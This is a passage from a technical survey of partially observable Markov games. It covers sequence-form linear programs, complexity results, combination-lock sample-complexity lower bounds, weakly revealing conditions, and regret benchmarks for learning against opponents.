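Here ∅ is the empty sequence, and σa is σ followed by the move a. If y is the corresponding list of variables for player 2, player 1's expected payoff is

Σ p(z) u(z) x(σ₁(z)) y(σ₂(z)),

where the sum is over the end points z of the tree, p(z) is the product of the chance probabilities on the way to z, u(z) is the payoff there, and σ₁(z) and σ₂(z) are the moves that the two players made. For a fixed x, this is linear in y, so finding player 2's best reply is a linear program. Every linear program has a dual with the same optimal value, in which a minimum becomes a maximum. Replacing player 2's minimization with its dual therefore leaves one linear program for the whole game. The actual probability of choosing a after σ is x(σa)/x(σ).

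Daphne Koller and Megiddo (1992) gave the first algorithm for such games whose running time is polynomial in the size of the tree. With Bernhard von Stengel, they then developed the linear program above, which grows linearly with the size of the tree. If player 1 could draw any of 20 cards, a payoff table would have to list all 2²⁰ (1,048,576) of player 1's deterministic policies, but the linear program would need only 40 move variables, two for each card.

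### The size of the tree

For a POMG, however, the tree grows exponentially with the horizon, and so does the time needed to solve the linear program. In the two-player tiger problem, each step has nine joint actions and four joint observations, so after nine steps the tree has 36⁹ branches, about 10¹⁴.

In 1997, Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian showed that a referee who privately questions two opposed players can settle every problem in EXP. This class lies between PSPACE, the class for one prover, and NEXP, the class for two cooperating provers. Since P and EXP differ, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every opposed game of this kind when the games are given by short rules.

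A payoff table of all the policies would be larger still. The double oracle algorithm, a common way to avoid building this table, starts with one policy per player. It repeatedly solves the small game among the policies found so far and adds each player's best reply to the solution. In practice it often needs only tens or hundreds of rounds, but Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, construct games on which it is very slow.

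In one of these games, each player secretly chooses a number with k binary digits, one digit per step. The player with the larger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly one. Both players should choose the largest possible number. The double oracle algorithm instead tends to add a number just one above the largest it has found, because that wins 2 points. If the starting policies are random, the expected number of rounds grows like 2ᵏ, although the game has only about k states. With 20 digits, that is on the order of a million rounds, and each round requires solving a POMDP for each player.

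Researchers also solve these games by dynamic programming without writing out the game tree. *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (2025) has each player's planner track a set of possible occupancy states, and proves that the resulting game preserves the solution of the original. The worst-case bounds still apply. Poker programs also exploit the tree structure and use many other shortcuts.

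### A team is a player who forgets

The sequence form requires perfect recall, which means that a player never forgets what it has observed or done. With perfect recall, only one sequence of a player's own moves leads to each of its information sets, so each set gives one equation.

A team breaks this condition. Two partners with the same reward are equivalent to one player who makes both partners' moves but, on the second partner's turn, no longer knows what the first partner saw or did. Several sequences can then lead to the same information set, and the player must behave the same way after all of them.

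Suppose that two partners and an opponent each secretly choose heads or tails. The partners win if they match each other and the opponent chooses the other side. If the partners follow a deterministic policy, the opponent can always beat them. If each partner tosses a separate fair coin, they win with probability ¼ whatever the opponent does, and no other independent choice guarantees more. If they can both see the same coin, they can win with probability ½. When they choose independently, the probability that both choose heads is the product of two separate probabilities, which the sequence form cannot turn into a single variable. The partners, treated as one player, are like a player who forgets earlier choices, and Koller and Megiddo showed that the best probabilities for such a player can even be irrational.

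Finding what a team can guarantee is NP-hard even if the whole tree is written out. Li and colleagues recount a short proof in which chance picks one clause of a logical formula, such as "a or b or not c". One partner sees the clause and names a part of it to make true. The other partner sees only which variable is in that part and sets the variable to true or false. The partners win if the chosen part is then true. If some assignment satisfies the whole formula, they can always win. If not, any policy for the second partner fails to satisfy at least one of the n clauses, so the partners win with probability at most 1 − 1/n, even if they randomise. The card game bridge, in which partners hold separate hands, motivated *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020), which also studies forgetful players.

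### Exact classes for games with hidden information

The table gives the complexity of deciding whether one side can guarantee a given expected payoff. Short rules can describe a game tree of exponential size, and a game has at most polynomially many moves. The results for deterministic policies come from Li and colleagues, who collected earlier theorems and proved the missing cases.

| Who seeks the guarantee, and against whom | Game written out as a tree | Game given by short rules |
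|---|---|---|
| One player against one, randomised policies | in P | EXP-complete |
| One player against one player or a team, deterministic policies, no chance moves | in P | PSPACE-complete |
| One player against one, deterministic policies, chance moves | NP-complete | NEXP-complete |
| A team against one player, deterministic policies | NP-complete | NEXP-complete |
| One player or a team against a team, deterministic policies, chance moves | complete for NP with an NP oracle | complete for NEXP with an NP oracle |

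Chance moves matter for deterministic strategies because they force a player to weigh positions it cannot tell apart. Without chance moves, a player with perfect recall can judge each action by its worst outcome across these positions and choose the action whose worst outcome is best. A computer can make these choices by working backwards through the game tree.

Gary Peterson, John Reif and Salman Azhar showed in 2001 that the problem is hard for a team even without chance moves. Their proof uses logical formulas in which one side sets some variables and the other side replies by setting the others, but each reply may depend only on certain variables. For example, "for every x there is a y equal to x" is true if y may depend on x and false if it may not. Deciding whether such a formula is true is NEXP-complete. If every reply may depend on everything that came before, the problem is only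 PSPACE-complete.

These results assume a limit on the length of the game. Reif (1984) studied the problem of deciding whether one player can force a certain win in a two-player game with hidden information and no such limit. The player can track the set of positions consistent with its observations, which turns the game into a larger one with nothing hidden. With n positions there are up to 2ⁿ such sets, and the problem is EXP-complete. If short rules describe exponentially many positions, the problem is complete for doubly exponential time.

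Peterson and Reif proved in 1979 that no algorithm can always decide whether two partners with separate private information can force a win against an opponent in a game of unlimited length. The rules can require the partners to state the steps of an arbitrary computation while the opponent secretly compares their statements. An algorithm that decided these games could therefore also decide whether any given program ever stops, which no algorithm can do.

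## How many games a learner must play

A learner that starts without the game's tables can need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the horizon, even with unlimited computing power, because each episode may give it almost no information.

### A lock that gives no feedback

The standard hard case is a combination lock. At each of H steps, a single player presses one of two buttons. One sequence of H presses opens the lock and earns a reward of 1, and every other sequence earns 0. The hidden state is "good" until the first wrong press and "bad" afterward, but the player observes the same thing in both states.

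Each failure rules out only the sequence the player just tried, because all wrong sequences look alike from start to finish. With 20 steps there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, sequences, so a player who works through them needs about half a million episodes on average.

Someone who has the tables can read the right sequence from them. Learning is also easy for a player who can see the state, because the first mistake in each game shows which button was wrong at that step, and so which one is right. That player opens the lock after at most 20 failures. Only a player who has neither the tables nor a view of the state has to search through the sequences.

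*PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford, 2016) proves that no method avoids this search. In its version of the lock, the player has K buttons. The right sequence of H presses earns 1 with probability ½ + ε, and every other sequence earns 1 with probability ½. Each sequence is like one arm of a slot machine with K^H arms. Telling a probability of ½ + ε from ½ takes about 1/ε² pulls of an arm, and pulling one arm gives no information about the others. Any learner therefore needs a number of episodes proportional to K^H/ε² to find the best arm reliably. With two buttons, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, the constants in the proof give a minimum of about 1.5 million episodes.

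Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that the learner still needs about K^H/ε² episodes if it looks only for the best memoryless policy, if it receives a list of K^H candidate value functions, one of which is exactly right, or if it knows that the transitions are deterministic.

The bound also applies to learning equilibria of POMGs, because a player whose partner does nothing still has to find the sequence. If two players must each press the right one of two buttons at each of 20 steps, there are four joint actions per step and 4²⁰ joint sequences, about 10¹².

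For a single player, the lock is also close to the worst possible case. Chen, Wang and colleagues note in *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) that an algorithm from 2005 can learn any POMDP in about A^H/ε² episodes, times a polynomial in the other quantities, where A is the number of actions. The factor A^H comes from exhaustive testing, because a player who acts at random does exactly what a given deterministic policy would have done in one episode out of A^H, on average.

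### Observations that distinguish the states

The lock is hard because its good and bad states produce the same observations. Liu and colleagues exclude such games with a condition on the joint emission matrix 𝕆, which has a row for each joint observation and a column for each state. If the probabilities of the states form the vector b, then the probabilities of the joint observations form the vector 𝕆b. The condition requires any change in b to produce a noticeable change in 𝕆b:

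‖𝕆x‖ ≥ α‖x‖ for every vector x with S entries,

where S is the number of states and ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. The largest α for which this holds is the S-th singular value of 𝕆. A POMG is α-weakly revealing if this value is at least α at every step, for some α above 0. Chi Jin and colleagues had introduced the same condition for a single player in 2020.

Suppose one state always produces "left", another always produces "right", and a third produces either with equal probability. Every pair of these states looks different, but an even mixture of the first two looks exactly like the third, so no amount of data on the observations at that step can separate them. The condition rules out such cases. It does not require any observation to identify the state, which is why its name includes "weakly". In the tiger problem, for example, a listener never becomes completely certain where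 the tiger is.

Suppose the players in the tiger example hear a growl at every step. One player's emission matrix 𝕆 has the columns (0.85, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.85). The vector x = (1, −1) is the difference between "certainly left" and "certainly right", and 𝕆x = (0.7, −0.7). The matrix shrinks x to 0.7 of its length and shrinks no other vector more, so α = 0.7.

With two players, the joint observations left–left, left–right, right–left and right–right have probabilities 0.7225, 0.1275, 0.1275 and 0.0225 if the tiger is on the left. If it is on the right, the order of the probabilities is reversed. Here 𝕆x = (0.7, 0, 0, −0.7), and α is again 0.7. If the sensors instead report either side with equal probability wherever the tiger is, the two columns are identical and α = 0.

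Only the joint observation has to be informative. The table gives α for each player's own observation and for the two together. In the last row, the two players hear growls from the same side if the tiger is on the left and from different sides if it is on the right. Either way, each player is equally likely to hear a growl from the left or the right.

| Sensors | Player 1 alone | Player 2 alone | Both together |
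|---|---|---|---|
| Both right 85% of the time | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Player 1 right 85% of the time, player 2 hears noise | 0.70 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Both hear noise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Growls match only if the tiger is on the left | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

In the last case, neither player learns anything about the tiger from the growls it hears, but someone who sees both players' records knows exactly where the tiger is. The game is therefore weakly revealing, even though each player alone is as badly informed as in the lock.

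In the second row, adding a useless sensor lowers α from 0.70 to 0.49 because α uses vector lengths, which shrink when the noise splits each informative observation into two less likely ones. The related condition of γ-observability adds up absolute differences instead, and gives 0.7 with or without the useless sensor. Faster algorithms for players who share information rely on this condition. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) proves that γ always lies between α/√S and 4α√O, where O is the number of observations.

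In the actual tiger game, the players hear noise after anyone opens a door. This adds a third state, "a door has just opened", in which all four joint observations have probability ¼. One player's growls no longer satisfy the weakly revealing condition, because noise has exactly the same distribution as an even mixture of "tiger left" and "tiger right". The joint observations still satisfy it, because the two players' growls match 74.5% of the time if a tiger caused them but only 50% of the time if they are noise. The third singular value of the joint matrix is about 0.19, so the game is weakly revealing.

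### Games with fewer observations than states

If a game has more states than joint observations, the emission matrix has too few rows to satisfy the condition. For this case, Liu and colleagues use an m-step matrix, which has a row for each sequence of m joint observations and m − 1 joint actions and a column for each state. Each entry is the probability of the row's observations if the players start in the column's state and take the row's actions. The game is m-step α-weakly revealing if the S-th singular value of this matrix is at least α.

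A window of m steps gives O^m × A^(m−1) rows, where A and O now count joint actions and joint observations. This number grows so quickly with m that a short window can give more rows than there are states. With 1,000 states, four joint observations and nine joint actions, two steps give 144 rows and three steps give 5,184.

Liu, Chung and colleagues show that it is enough if, at each step, some sequence of m − 1 actions produces revealing observations, so not every action has to be informative. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) gives an example with one player, who can choose whether to measure the hidden state. If the reward depends only on the part of the state that the player always sees, every such problem satisfies the two-step condition with α = 1.

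Longer windows make learning harder, because the learner may have to find the revealing actions by trial and error. Liu, Chung and colleagues construct m-step games, with α at least 1, in which every learner needs on the order of A^(m−1) episodes. With nine joint actions, A^(m−1) is 81 when m = 3 and about 390 million when m = 10.

### Optimistic maximum likelihood

For weakly revealing games, Liu and colleagues give an algorithm that needs only polynomially many episodes when there are few players. It uses self-play, meaning one program controls all the players. During an episode, each player chooses actions using only its own history. Afterwards, the program receives every player's observations and actions. The program is given the reward functions but not the initial, transition or emission probabilities. A complete set of these probabilities is called a model.

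The algorithm has the following steps:

1. Start with the set of all models of the right size whose joint emission matrices have an S-th singular value of at least α.
2. For each player and each deterministic joint policy, find the model in the set that gives that player the highest value, and enter this optimistic value in a table.
3. Treat the tables as the payoffs of a one-step game in which each player picks a whole policy, and compute an equilibrium of that game. It can be a Nash, correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium, depending on which kind the user wants.
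4. Play one episode with this joint policy and record all the observations and actions.
5. Calculate how probable each model makes all the records so far. Keep the models whose log-likelihood is within β of the highest, discard the others and return to step 2.

After K episodes, the program outputs one of the K joint policies, chosen at random. Mixing several Nash equilibria would correlate the players' choices, so the result would usually not be a Nash equilibrium.

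As an example of step 5, suppose both players listen once per episode in the tiger problem and hear matching growls in 298 of 400 episodes. The growls should match in 74.5% of episodes if each growl is right 85% of the time, and in 62.5% if each is right only 75% of the time. The records are about 440,000 times as likely under the 85% model, a log-likelihood difference of 13. With β = 10, the program would discard the 75% model.

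The margin β keeps the learner from discarding the true model, which rarely fits random data best but almost always fits nearly as well as the best model. Liu and colleagues set β proportional to H(S²A + SO), roughly the number of entries in a model's tables, times logarithmic factors. The players' policies do not affect the comparison between models, because they multiply the probability of a record by the same factor under every model.

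Step 2 makes the program explore, because an untried joint policy has a high entry as long as some model in the set gives it a high value. If the players follow that policy and the model is wrong, their observations tend to contradict the model, and the program eventually discards it.

### Why the equilibrium improves

Let πᵏ be the joint policy in episode k, Vᵢ the true value to player i and V̄ᵢ the optimistic value in the table. As long as the true model is in the set, V̄ᵢ(π) is at least Vᵢ(π) for every joint policy π. Suppose that player i alone switches to another policy, which changes the joint policy to π′. Then

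Vᵢ(π′) − Vᵢ(πᵏ) ≤ V̄ᵢ(π′) − Vᵢ(πᵏ) ≤ V̄ᵢ(πᵏ) − Vᵢ(πᵏ).

The first inequality holds because the table never underestimates a policy's value, and the second because πᵏ is an equilibrium of the table. By deviating, a player can therefore gain at most the amount by which the table overestimates the value of πᵏ. The players have just followed πᵏ, so their records help correct this error.

The remaining task is to bound the total overestimate, and this is where α matters. Liu, Chung and colleagues, who developed the one-player version of the algorithm, write the probability of an episode as a product of matrices, one for each observation o and action a:

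B(o, a) = 𝕆′ · T(a) · diag(𝕆(o | ·)) · 𝕆⁺

The rightmost factor, 𝕆⁺, is the pseudo-inverse of the emission matrix, which turns a prediction about observations back into a distribution over states. The diagonal matrix then weights each state by how likely it makes the observation o, T(a) moves the state forward under the action a, and 𝕆′ predicts the next observation. 𝕆⁺ can magnify errors by up to 1/α, and if α = 0 the conversion back to states is impossible, as in the lock, where "good" and "bad" give identical predictions until the end. If α is above 0, the matrices have a fixed, moderate size, so a model can be badly wrong about new episodes only a limited number of times before the records rule it out.

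Liu and colleagues apply the same analysis to several players by treating them as one player who takes the joint actions and sees the joint observations. This works because estimating the model does not depend on who saw what. Private information matters only in step 3, where the table lists joint policies in which each player relies on its own history.

### The guarantee and its price

Liu and colleagues define regret as the sum, over episodes, of the largest amount that any player could have gained by deviating. With high probability, the regret after k episodes is at most of the order of

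(S²AO/α²) × √(k(S²A + SO)),

times a power of H and logarithmic factors. The average regret per episode therefore falls like 1/√k, and an ε-approximate equilibrium takes about 1/ε² episodes, times a polynomial in S, A, O, H and 1/α. To halve ε, the learner has to play about four times as many episodes. In general, no algorithm can improve on the growth with √k or on 1/ε².

A polynomial bound can still be large. For the three-state tiger problem, with S = 3, A = 9, O = 4 and α = 0.19, the formula gives about 7.5 billion/ε² episodes before the factors for H are included. This is an upper limit, and the algorithm may need far fewer. The theorem also assumes that players can observe their rewards, so the tiger problem would have to be changed before the theorem applied to it.

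The computing time is much worse. The table in step 2 has an entry for every deterministic joint policy, so its size grows doubly exponentially with the horizon, and each entry requires a search over infinitely many models. Liu, Chung and colleagues note that the obvious implementation for one player also takes too long, with time exponential in H(S²A + SO).

Posterior sampling avoids the search for the most optimistic model by drawing a plausible model at random. *Posterior Sampling for Competitive RL* (Qiu, Dai and colleagues, 2023) proves that, with two opposing players, this method learns a class of games that includes weakly revealing ones, with regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. But both players in the paper's model act on the same complete record of observations and actions, so the result does not cover private information, the feature that makes general POMGs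 difficult to plan for.

The number of episodes also grows exponentially with the number of players, because A and O are products over all players. Adding a player with three actions and two observations multiplies A by 3 and O by 2. When S²A is much larger than SO, the bound on the number of episodes grows roughly like A³O², so adding this player multiplies the bound by about 108, even if S and α stay the same.

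This can matter a lot in extensive-form games such as poker. Liu and colleagues prove that these games are weakly revealing with α = 1 if the state consists of all the players' current information sets, since the joint observation then identifies the state. If two players have 1,000 information sets each, there can be up to a million states, whereas the number of episodes that specialised algorithms need grows only with the sum of the information sets, 2,000.

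Any POMG becomes weakly revealing in the same way if the state is the full record of the episode, but the number of states then grows exponentially with the horizon. In the lock with 20 steps, a state would have to record every button pressed, so the last step alone would have up to a million states. The polynomial bound is therefore useful only when S is small.

The guarantee applies only to self-play. Liu and colleagues also prove an exponential lower bound for a learner facing an opponent it does not control, even when α = 1. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) obtains regret of order √T over T episodes by restricting how the opponent reacts.

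### How much of the cost is unavoidable

A simple variation on the lock shows that a learner needs more episodes when observations are weak. Suppose that at each step the player sees the true state with probability α and a meaningless signal otherwise. The second singular value of the emission matrix is then α. The player gets a useful clue only about once every 1/(αH) episodes and must either wait for clues or guess the whole sequence. Liu, Chung and colleagues prove that every learner needs at least on the order of 1/(αH) or A^(H−1) episodes, whichever is smaller.

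Chen and colleagues prove a much tighter version of this bound for a single player. The table compares their lower bounds with the best algorithms known in 2023. It omits powers of H and logarithms, and applies when O is at least SA and A^H is very large.

| Condition | Episodes that are enough | Episodes that some problems require |
|---|---|---|
| One-step α-weakly revealing | S²OA/(α²ε²) | S√O·A/(α²ε²) |
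| m-step α-weakly revealing | S²OA^m/(α²ε²) | (S^1.5 + SA)·√O·A^(m−1)/(α²ε²) |

The factors 1/α² and 1/ε² appear in both columns, so their product is necessary. If the observations are half as informative and the learner wants twice the accuracy, it needs sixteen times as many episodes. The remaining gap for the one-step condition is a factor of S√O. Chen and colleagues define α with a slightly different measure of length, so its value for a given problem can differ from the singular value. Their lower bounds also apply to POMGs, because POMDPs are a special case.

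The hard problems in the proof combine a lock with a statistical test. The learner can take a special action that ends the episode and shows one of O symbols. If the state was bad, all the symbols are equally likely, and if it was good, some are slightly more likely than others. Distinguishing the two cases takes about √O/σ² samples, where σ measures how uneven the distribution is for good states. With 10,000 symbols and σ = 0.1, that is about 10,000 samples. The learner must also find the one combination of state, step and action that leads into the lock, and must run the test for each candidate.

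The special button also explains why regret is higher under the multi-step condition than under the one-step condition. When pressing it gives information but no reward, the learner cannot explore and collect reward at the same time. Suppose it spends N episodes exploring, loses about 1 in each, and then falls short of the optimum by about 1/√N in each of T further episodes. The total loss, N + T/√N, is smallest when N is about T^(2/3), which makes the loss of order T^(2/3) too. Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate for every multi-step problem unless its loss is exponential in H. Over a million episodes, this loss is of the order of 10,000. Under the one-step condition, the learner receives information whatever it does, and the loss is of the order of 1,000.

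The multi-step algorithm of Liu and colleagues makes this division between exploring and earning. For every joint policy it computes, it plays H − m + 1 episodes. In each, the players follow the policy for a different number of steps, from 0 to H − m, and then act at random. The total shortfall of the computed policies grows at the usual rate, like √k, but the players earn less than these policies would because they act at random for part of most episodes.

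### Other ways to make learning feasible

A learner also doesn't need revealing observations if it sees the hidden states after each episode, for example in a simulator's log. *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (2023) proves that about (SOH⁵ + SAH⁴)/ε² episodes are enough for a single player. This bound does not depend on α, so it holds even if the observations are uninformative. The factor SO/ε² is unavoidable. In the lock, the log would show the step where the player made its first mistake, so the player would again fail at most 20 times.

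Learning with many players is easier when they barely affect each other. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, assume independent transitions and observations, as for the two robots on a grid, so the players affect each other only through their rewards. The rewards must also have a potential, a single function that changes by the same amount as a player's own reward whenever that player alone changes its state or action. The simplest example is a reward that all players share.

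Their third assumption, filter stability, makes old information matter less over time. If two different histories continue with the same action and observation, the distance between the beliefs they lead to must shrink by at least a fraction ρ. With ρ = 0.2, at most about 1% of an initial difference remains after 20 steps. A player can therefore act on a window of its most recent observations and actions with little loss.

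Under these assumptions, and if play reaches the relevant windows often enough, each player can learn by itself from its own observations, actions and rewards. Together the players reach an approximate Nash equilibrium after a quasi-polynomial number of episodes, which does not grow exponentially with the number of players. The equilibrium may be much worse than the team optimum. Jordan and Kamgarpour simulated a game in which players share a transmission channel and a cooperative grid world. They found that the algorithm converged and that longer windows gave better approximations.

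Assuming filter stability excludes some simple problems. In the one-player tiger problem, a player who has heard two growls from the right gives the left door a 3% chance of hiding the tiger, and one who has heard a growl from each side gives it 50%. If both then hear a growl from the left, the probabilities become 15% and 85%. The gap between their beliefs has grown from 47 to 70 percentage points, because the tiger does not move while the player listens and every old growl remains relevant.

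## Learning against opponents the learner does not control

In self-play, one program chooses every player's policy and reads every player's records. A poker player, a trading firm or a company defending its network controls only its own policy. The other players may be hostile, or may play so badly that the learner never sees much of the game, so the learner can't expect to find an equilibrium. It aims for low regret instead, and how hard that is depends on the benchmark used to measure regret.

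### Three benchmarks

Suppose an opponent at rock-paper-scissors plays rock for 500 games and then paper for 500. Choosing uniformly at random guarantees the game's max-min value, an expected payoff of 0, but playing paper throughout would win 500 games and tie the rest. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) uses this example to argue that a good learner should also exploit weak opponents. Its benchmark is the best fixed policy in hindsight, the one that would have earned the most against the policies the opponent used.

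The hindsight benchmark assumes that the opponent would have made the same moves whatever the learner did. Suppose two players play 1,000 games, choosing each time to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other 0. The opponent cooperates in the first game and then copies the learner's previous move. A learner who always defects earns 1,004. Under the hindsight benchmark, this learner has lost nothing, because defecting earns more against each of the opponent's moves. Under a benchmark that accounts for the opponent's reactions, the learner has lost 1,996, because always cooperating would have earned 3,000.

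| Benchmark | What it assumes about the opponent | Benchmark total | Learner's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min value | it does the worst it can | 1,000 | −4 |
| Best fixed policy in hindsight | it repeats its recorded moves | 1,004 | 0 |
| Best fixed policy, with reactions | it reacts to the new policy as it would have | 3,000 | 1,996 |

The last row is policy regret, which counts as a loss the cooperation the learner would have received if it had always cooperated. The max-min value is never higher than either of the other two benchmarks, because a max-min policy earns at least that value against any opponent.

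### An opponent whose view is secret

A learner can need exponentially many episodes even to achieve the max-min value. Liu and colleagues prove that, for every L, there is a two-player zero-sum game whose horizon and numbers of states, actions and observations are at most proportional to L, in which the learner's regret after k episodes is of order min(2^L, k) with probability at least ½. The opponent follows the same deterministic policy in every episode. The learner knows that policy, the transitions and the rewards, and it sees the state at every step. The only thing it doesn't know is which states the opponent can see.

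In this game, the learner starts in the upper or lower half of a board with equal probability. At each step, it moves forward to one of two circles in the same half. One circle of each pair is red and the other black, in a random arrangement that stays the same from episode to episode. The learner sees which circle it is on but not the circle's colour. The opponent sees the learner's position when the circle is red and nothing when it is black. After the last move, the opponent guesses which half the learner is in, and the learner earns 1 if the guess is wrong.

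The learner's best plan is to step only on black circles. The opponent then learns nothing and guesses wrong half the time, so the max-min value is ½. The opponent in the proof names the correct half if it has seen the learner on a red circle and otherwise guesses "upper", so the learner can win only if it is in the lower half and every circle on its route is black.

With 20 moves there are 2²⁰ routes through the lower half, and only one is safe. After a loss, the learner knows that its route touched red, but not where. It learns nothing from episodes in the upper half. On average, it needs about a million episodes to earn its first reward, while someone who knew the colours would win half the games.

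This is the combination lock again, with the colours as the combination. Against a fixed opponent, the learner faces a POMDP whose hidden state includes what the opponent has seen. The learner's own observations give no information about that part of the state until the final guess. The joint observations identify the state perfectly, so the game is weakly revealing with α = 1, but this helps only a learner who sees both players' observations.

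### Watching the replay

Dota, StarCraft and poker players can often watch a finished game from the other side's point of view. Liu and colleagues therefore consider a setting in which all players reveal their observations and actions after each episode. In the game with the circles, the replay of a single episode in the lower half shows the colour of one circle in each pair, which also determines the colour of the other.

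For weakly revealing games in general, the learner can use an adapted form of optimistic maximum likelihood, which keeps every model that fits the records almost as well as the best one. Before each episode, the learner finds the model in this set with the highest max-min value and plays the policy that achieves it. After the episode, it adds the replay to its records and discards the models that no longer fit well enough.

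The learner can do this without knowing the opponents' policies. As in self-play, the policies multiply the probability of a complete record by the same factor under every model, so they cancel when the learner compares two models θ and θ′:

log P(record | θ) − log P(record | θ′) = log P(observations | actions, θ) − log P(observations | actions, θ′)

Suppose a replay of the tiger problem shows that both players listened and heard matching growls, and the opponent listens with some unknown probability q. If the learner was certain to listen, the record has probability 0.745q if growls are right 85% of the time and 0.625q if they are right 75% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.19 because q cancels. Without the replay, the learner would have to sum over everything the opponent might have seen and done. Each term would contain a different factor from the opponent's policy,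 so these factors would not cancel in the ratio.

To bound the regret, let πᵏ be the learner's policy in episode k, gᵏ the opponents' joint policy, θᵏ the optimistic model and θ* the true one. As long as θ* is in the set, the true max-min value is at most the max-min value under θᵏ. That in turn is at most V(πᵏ, gᵏ; θᵏ), the learner's value under θᵏ against the actual opponents, because they may not be the worst possible ones. The learner's shortfall in episode k is therefore at most

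V(πᵏ, gᵏ; θᵏ) − V(πᵏ, gᵏ; θ*).

This is the optimistic model's error on the policies that the players have just used, and the replay gives evidence about exactly those policies. The errors add up to order √k, with the same dependence on S, A, O and α as in self-play, even if the opponents change their policies arbitrarily in every episode. Computing time remains a problem because the learner must search through all the models and all its history-dependent policies.

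Replays don't help in some games that self-play can learn. Liu and colleagues give the second player in a lock game an extra button that makes the next observation show whether the combination so far is right. The button makes the game weakly revealing over two steps. In self-play, the program has the second player press it. A real opponent has no reason to, because pressing it never lowers the learner's reward. If the opponent never presses it, the learner has to try every combination, even if replays show it everything the opponent saw and did.

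### Competing with hindsight

The hindsight benchmark is too demanding even in Markov games, where both players see the state and each other's actions. Liu, Wang and Jin prove that regret against it can be of order min(K, 2^H) after K episodes of H steps, in a game where the numbers of states and actions do not grow with H. The opponent in this game follows one fixed policy, which may depend on the whole history of the episode.

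The proof uses the opponent to simulate a POMDP. The learner and the opponent take turns, and after each of the learner's actions, the opponent's action determines the next state, which represents the POMDP's next observation. The opponent remembers the whole episode, so it can draw that observation with the probability it would have in the POMDP. A POMDP with O observations and A actions becomes a Markov game with OA + O states and twice as many steps. For example, a lock with two buttons and three possible observations ("nothing yet", "open" and "failed") needs only nine states. The learner sees the full state of the game, but the state of the lock is stored only in the opponent's memory.

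Restricting the opponent to Markov policies, which depend only on the current state and step, barely makes learning easier. If the opponent picks one of H unknown Markov policies at random before each episode, the regret can still be of order min(K, 2^H)/H. The learner does not know which policy it is facing, so the opponent's choice of policy acts as a hidden state.

The learner does much better if the opponent reveals its whole policy after each episode, because the learner can then calculate how well any other policy would have done in that episode. Liu, Wang and Jin give an algorithm whose regret against the best Markov policy grows like √K. If the benchmark includes history-dependent policies, however, the exponential lower bound applies again.

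Their example has a single state, two actions per player and a reward of 1 if the learner matches the opponent's final action. The opponent chooses all its actions by tossing coins before the episode, so no learner can expect more than ½ per episode. Over 500 episodes of 20 steps, the opponent's first 19 actions will probably never repeat exactly. A policy chosen in hindsight can therefore use them to identify the episode and look up the final action, earning a total of about 500 while the learner earns about 250. The coin tosses have no pattern to learn, so the gap reflects a weakness of the benchmark more than of the learner.

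Learning is also computationally hard, even when the learner knows the game, the opponent picks from a small known set of Markov policies and reveals its choice after each episode, and the benchmark includes only Markov policies. If a polynomial-time algorithm in this setting had regret that was polynomial in the size of the game and grew more slowly than K, every problem in NP would have a fast randomised algorithm, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

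Markov games are POMGs with α = 1, so these lower bounds also apply to POMGs. Replays would not help the learner in the first construction, because it already sees all the states and actions.

Researchers have made more progress on regret against the max-min value, even when the learner can't see the opponent's actions. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gave an algorithm with regret of order K^(2/3), however many actions the opponents have. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) introduced a benchmark between the max-min value and hindsight. It is computed by solving the game backwards, but at each state the opponent may use only action probabilities that it used there in some episode. If the opponent never changes its policy, this is the same as the hindsight benchmark.

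Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) proved in November, in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, that regret of order √K is possible for this benchmark whatever Markov policies the opponent uses, though their algorithm is not computationally efficient. In these games both players see the state, so the learner knows what the opponent sees, unlike the learner among the red and black circles.

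### Opponents who react

Policy regret compares the learner's rewards with those of the best fixed policy, counting the opponent's reactions to that policy. Let R(π) be the policy that the opponent settles on if the learner keeps playing π, and let πᵗ and gᵗ be the two players' policies in episode t. The policy regret over T episodes is

max over π of Σₜ [V(π, R(π)) − V(πᵗ, gᵗ)].

*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) shows that the benchmark takes a familiar form in two cases. If the opponent always responds in the worst way for the learner, the benchmark is the max-min value. If the opponent maximises its own reward, the benchmark is what a leader can earn in a Stackelberg equilibrium, where the leader commits to a policy and the other player then responds to it.

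Some opponents make low policy regret impossible, even if the learner sees the state and the opponent's actions. An opponent with unlimited memory can punish the learner forever for its first policy, so regret grows in proportion to T. Limiting the opponent's memory to the learner's last few policies is not enough if the opponent can change how it responds over time. Such an opponent can ignore the learner and play any sequence of policies, in which case policy regret equals hindsight regret, which can be exponential.

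An opponent with a short memory and a fixed response rule can still respond well for the learner to one policy and badly to all others. With two actions, four states and five steps, there are 2²⁰ deterministic Markov policies, and the learner learns nothing about the rest by trying one. Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore assume that the opponent responds similarly to similar policies, and they obtain policy regret of order √T. *Policy-Regret Minimization in Markov Games with Function Approximation* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2025) extends this rate to much larger games.

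### Separating the world from the opponent

Arora extends this line of work to POMGs and again obtains policy regret of order √T. The learner sees only its own observations and actions and gets no replays, so the result depends on strong assumptions about the opponent and the game.

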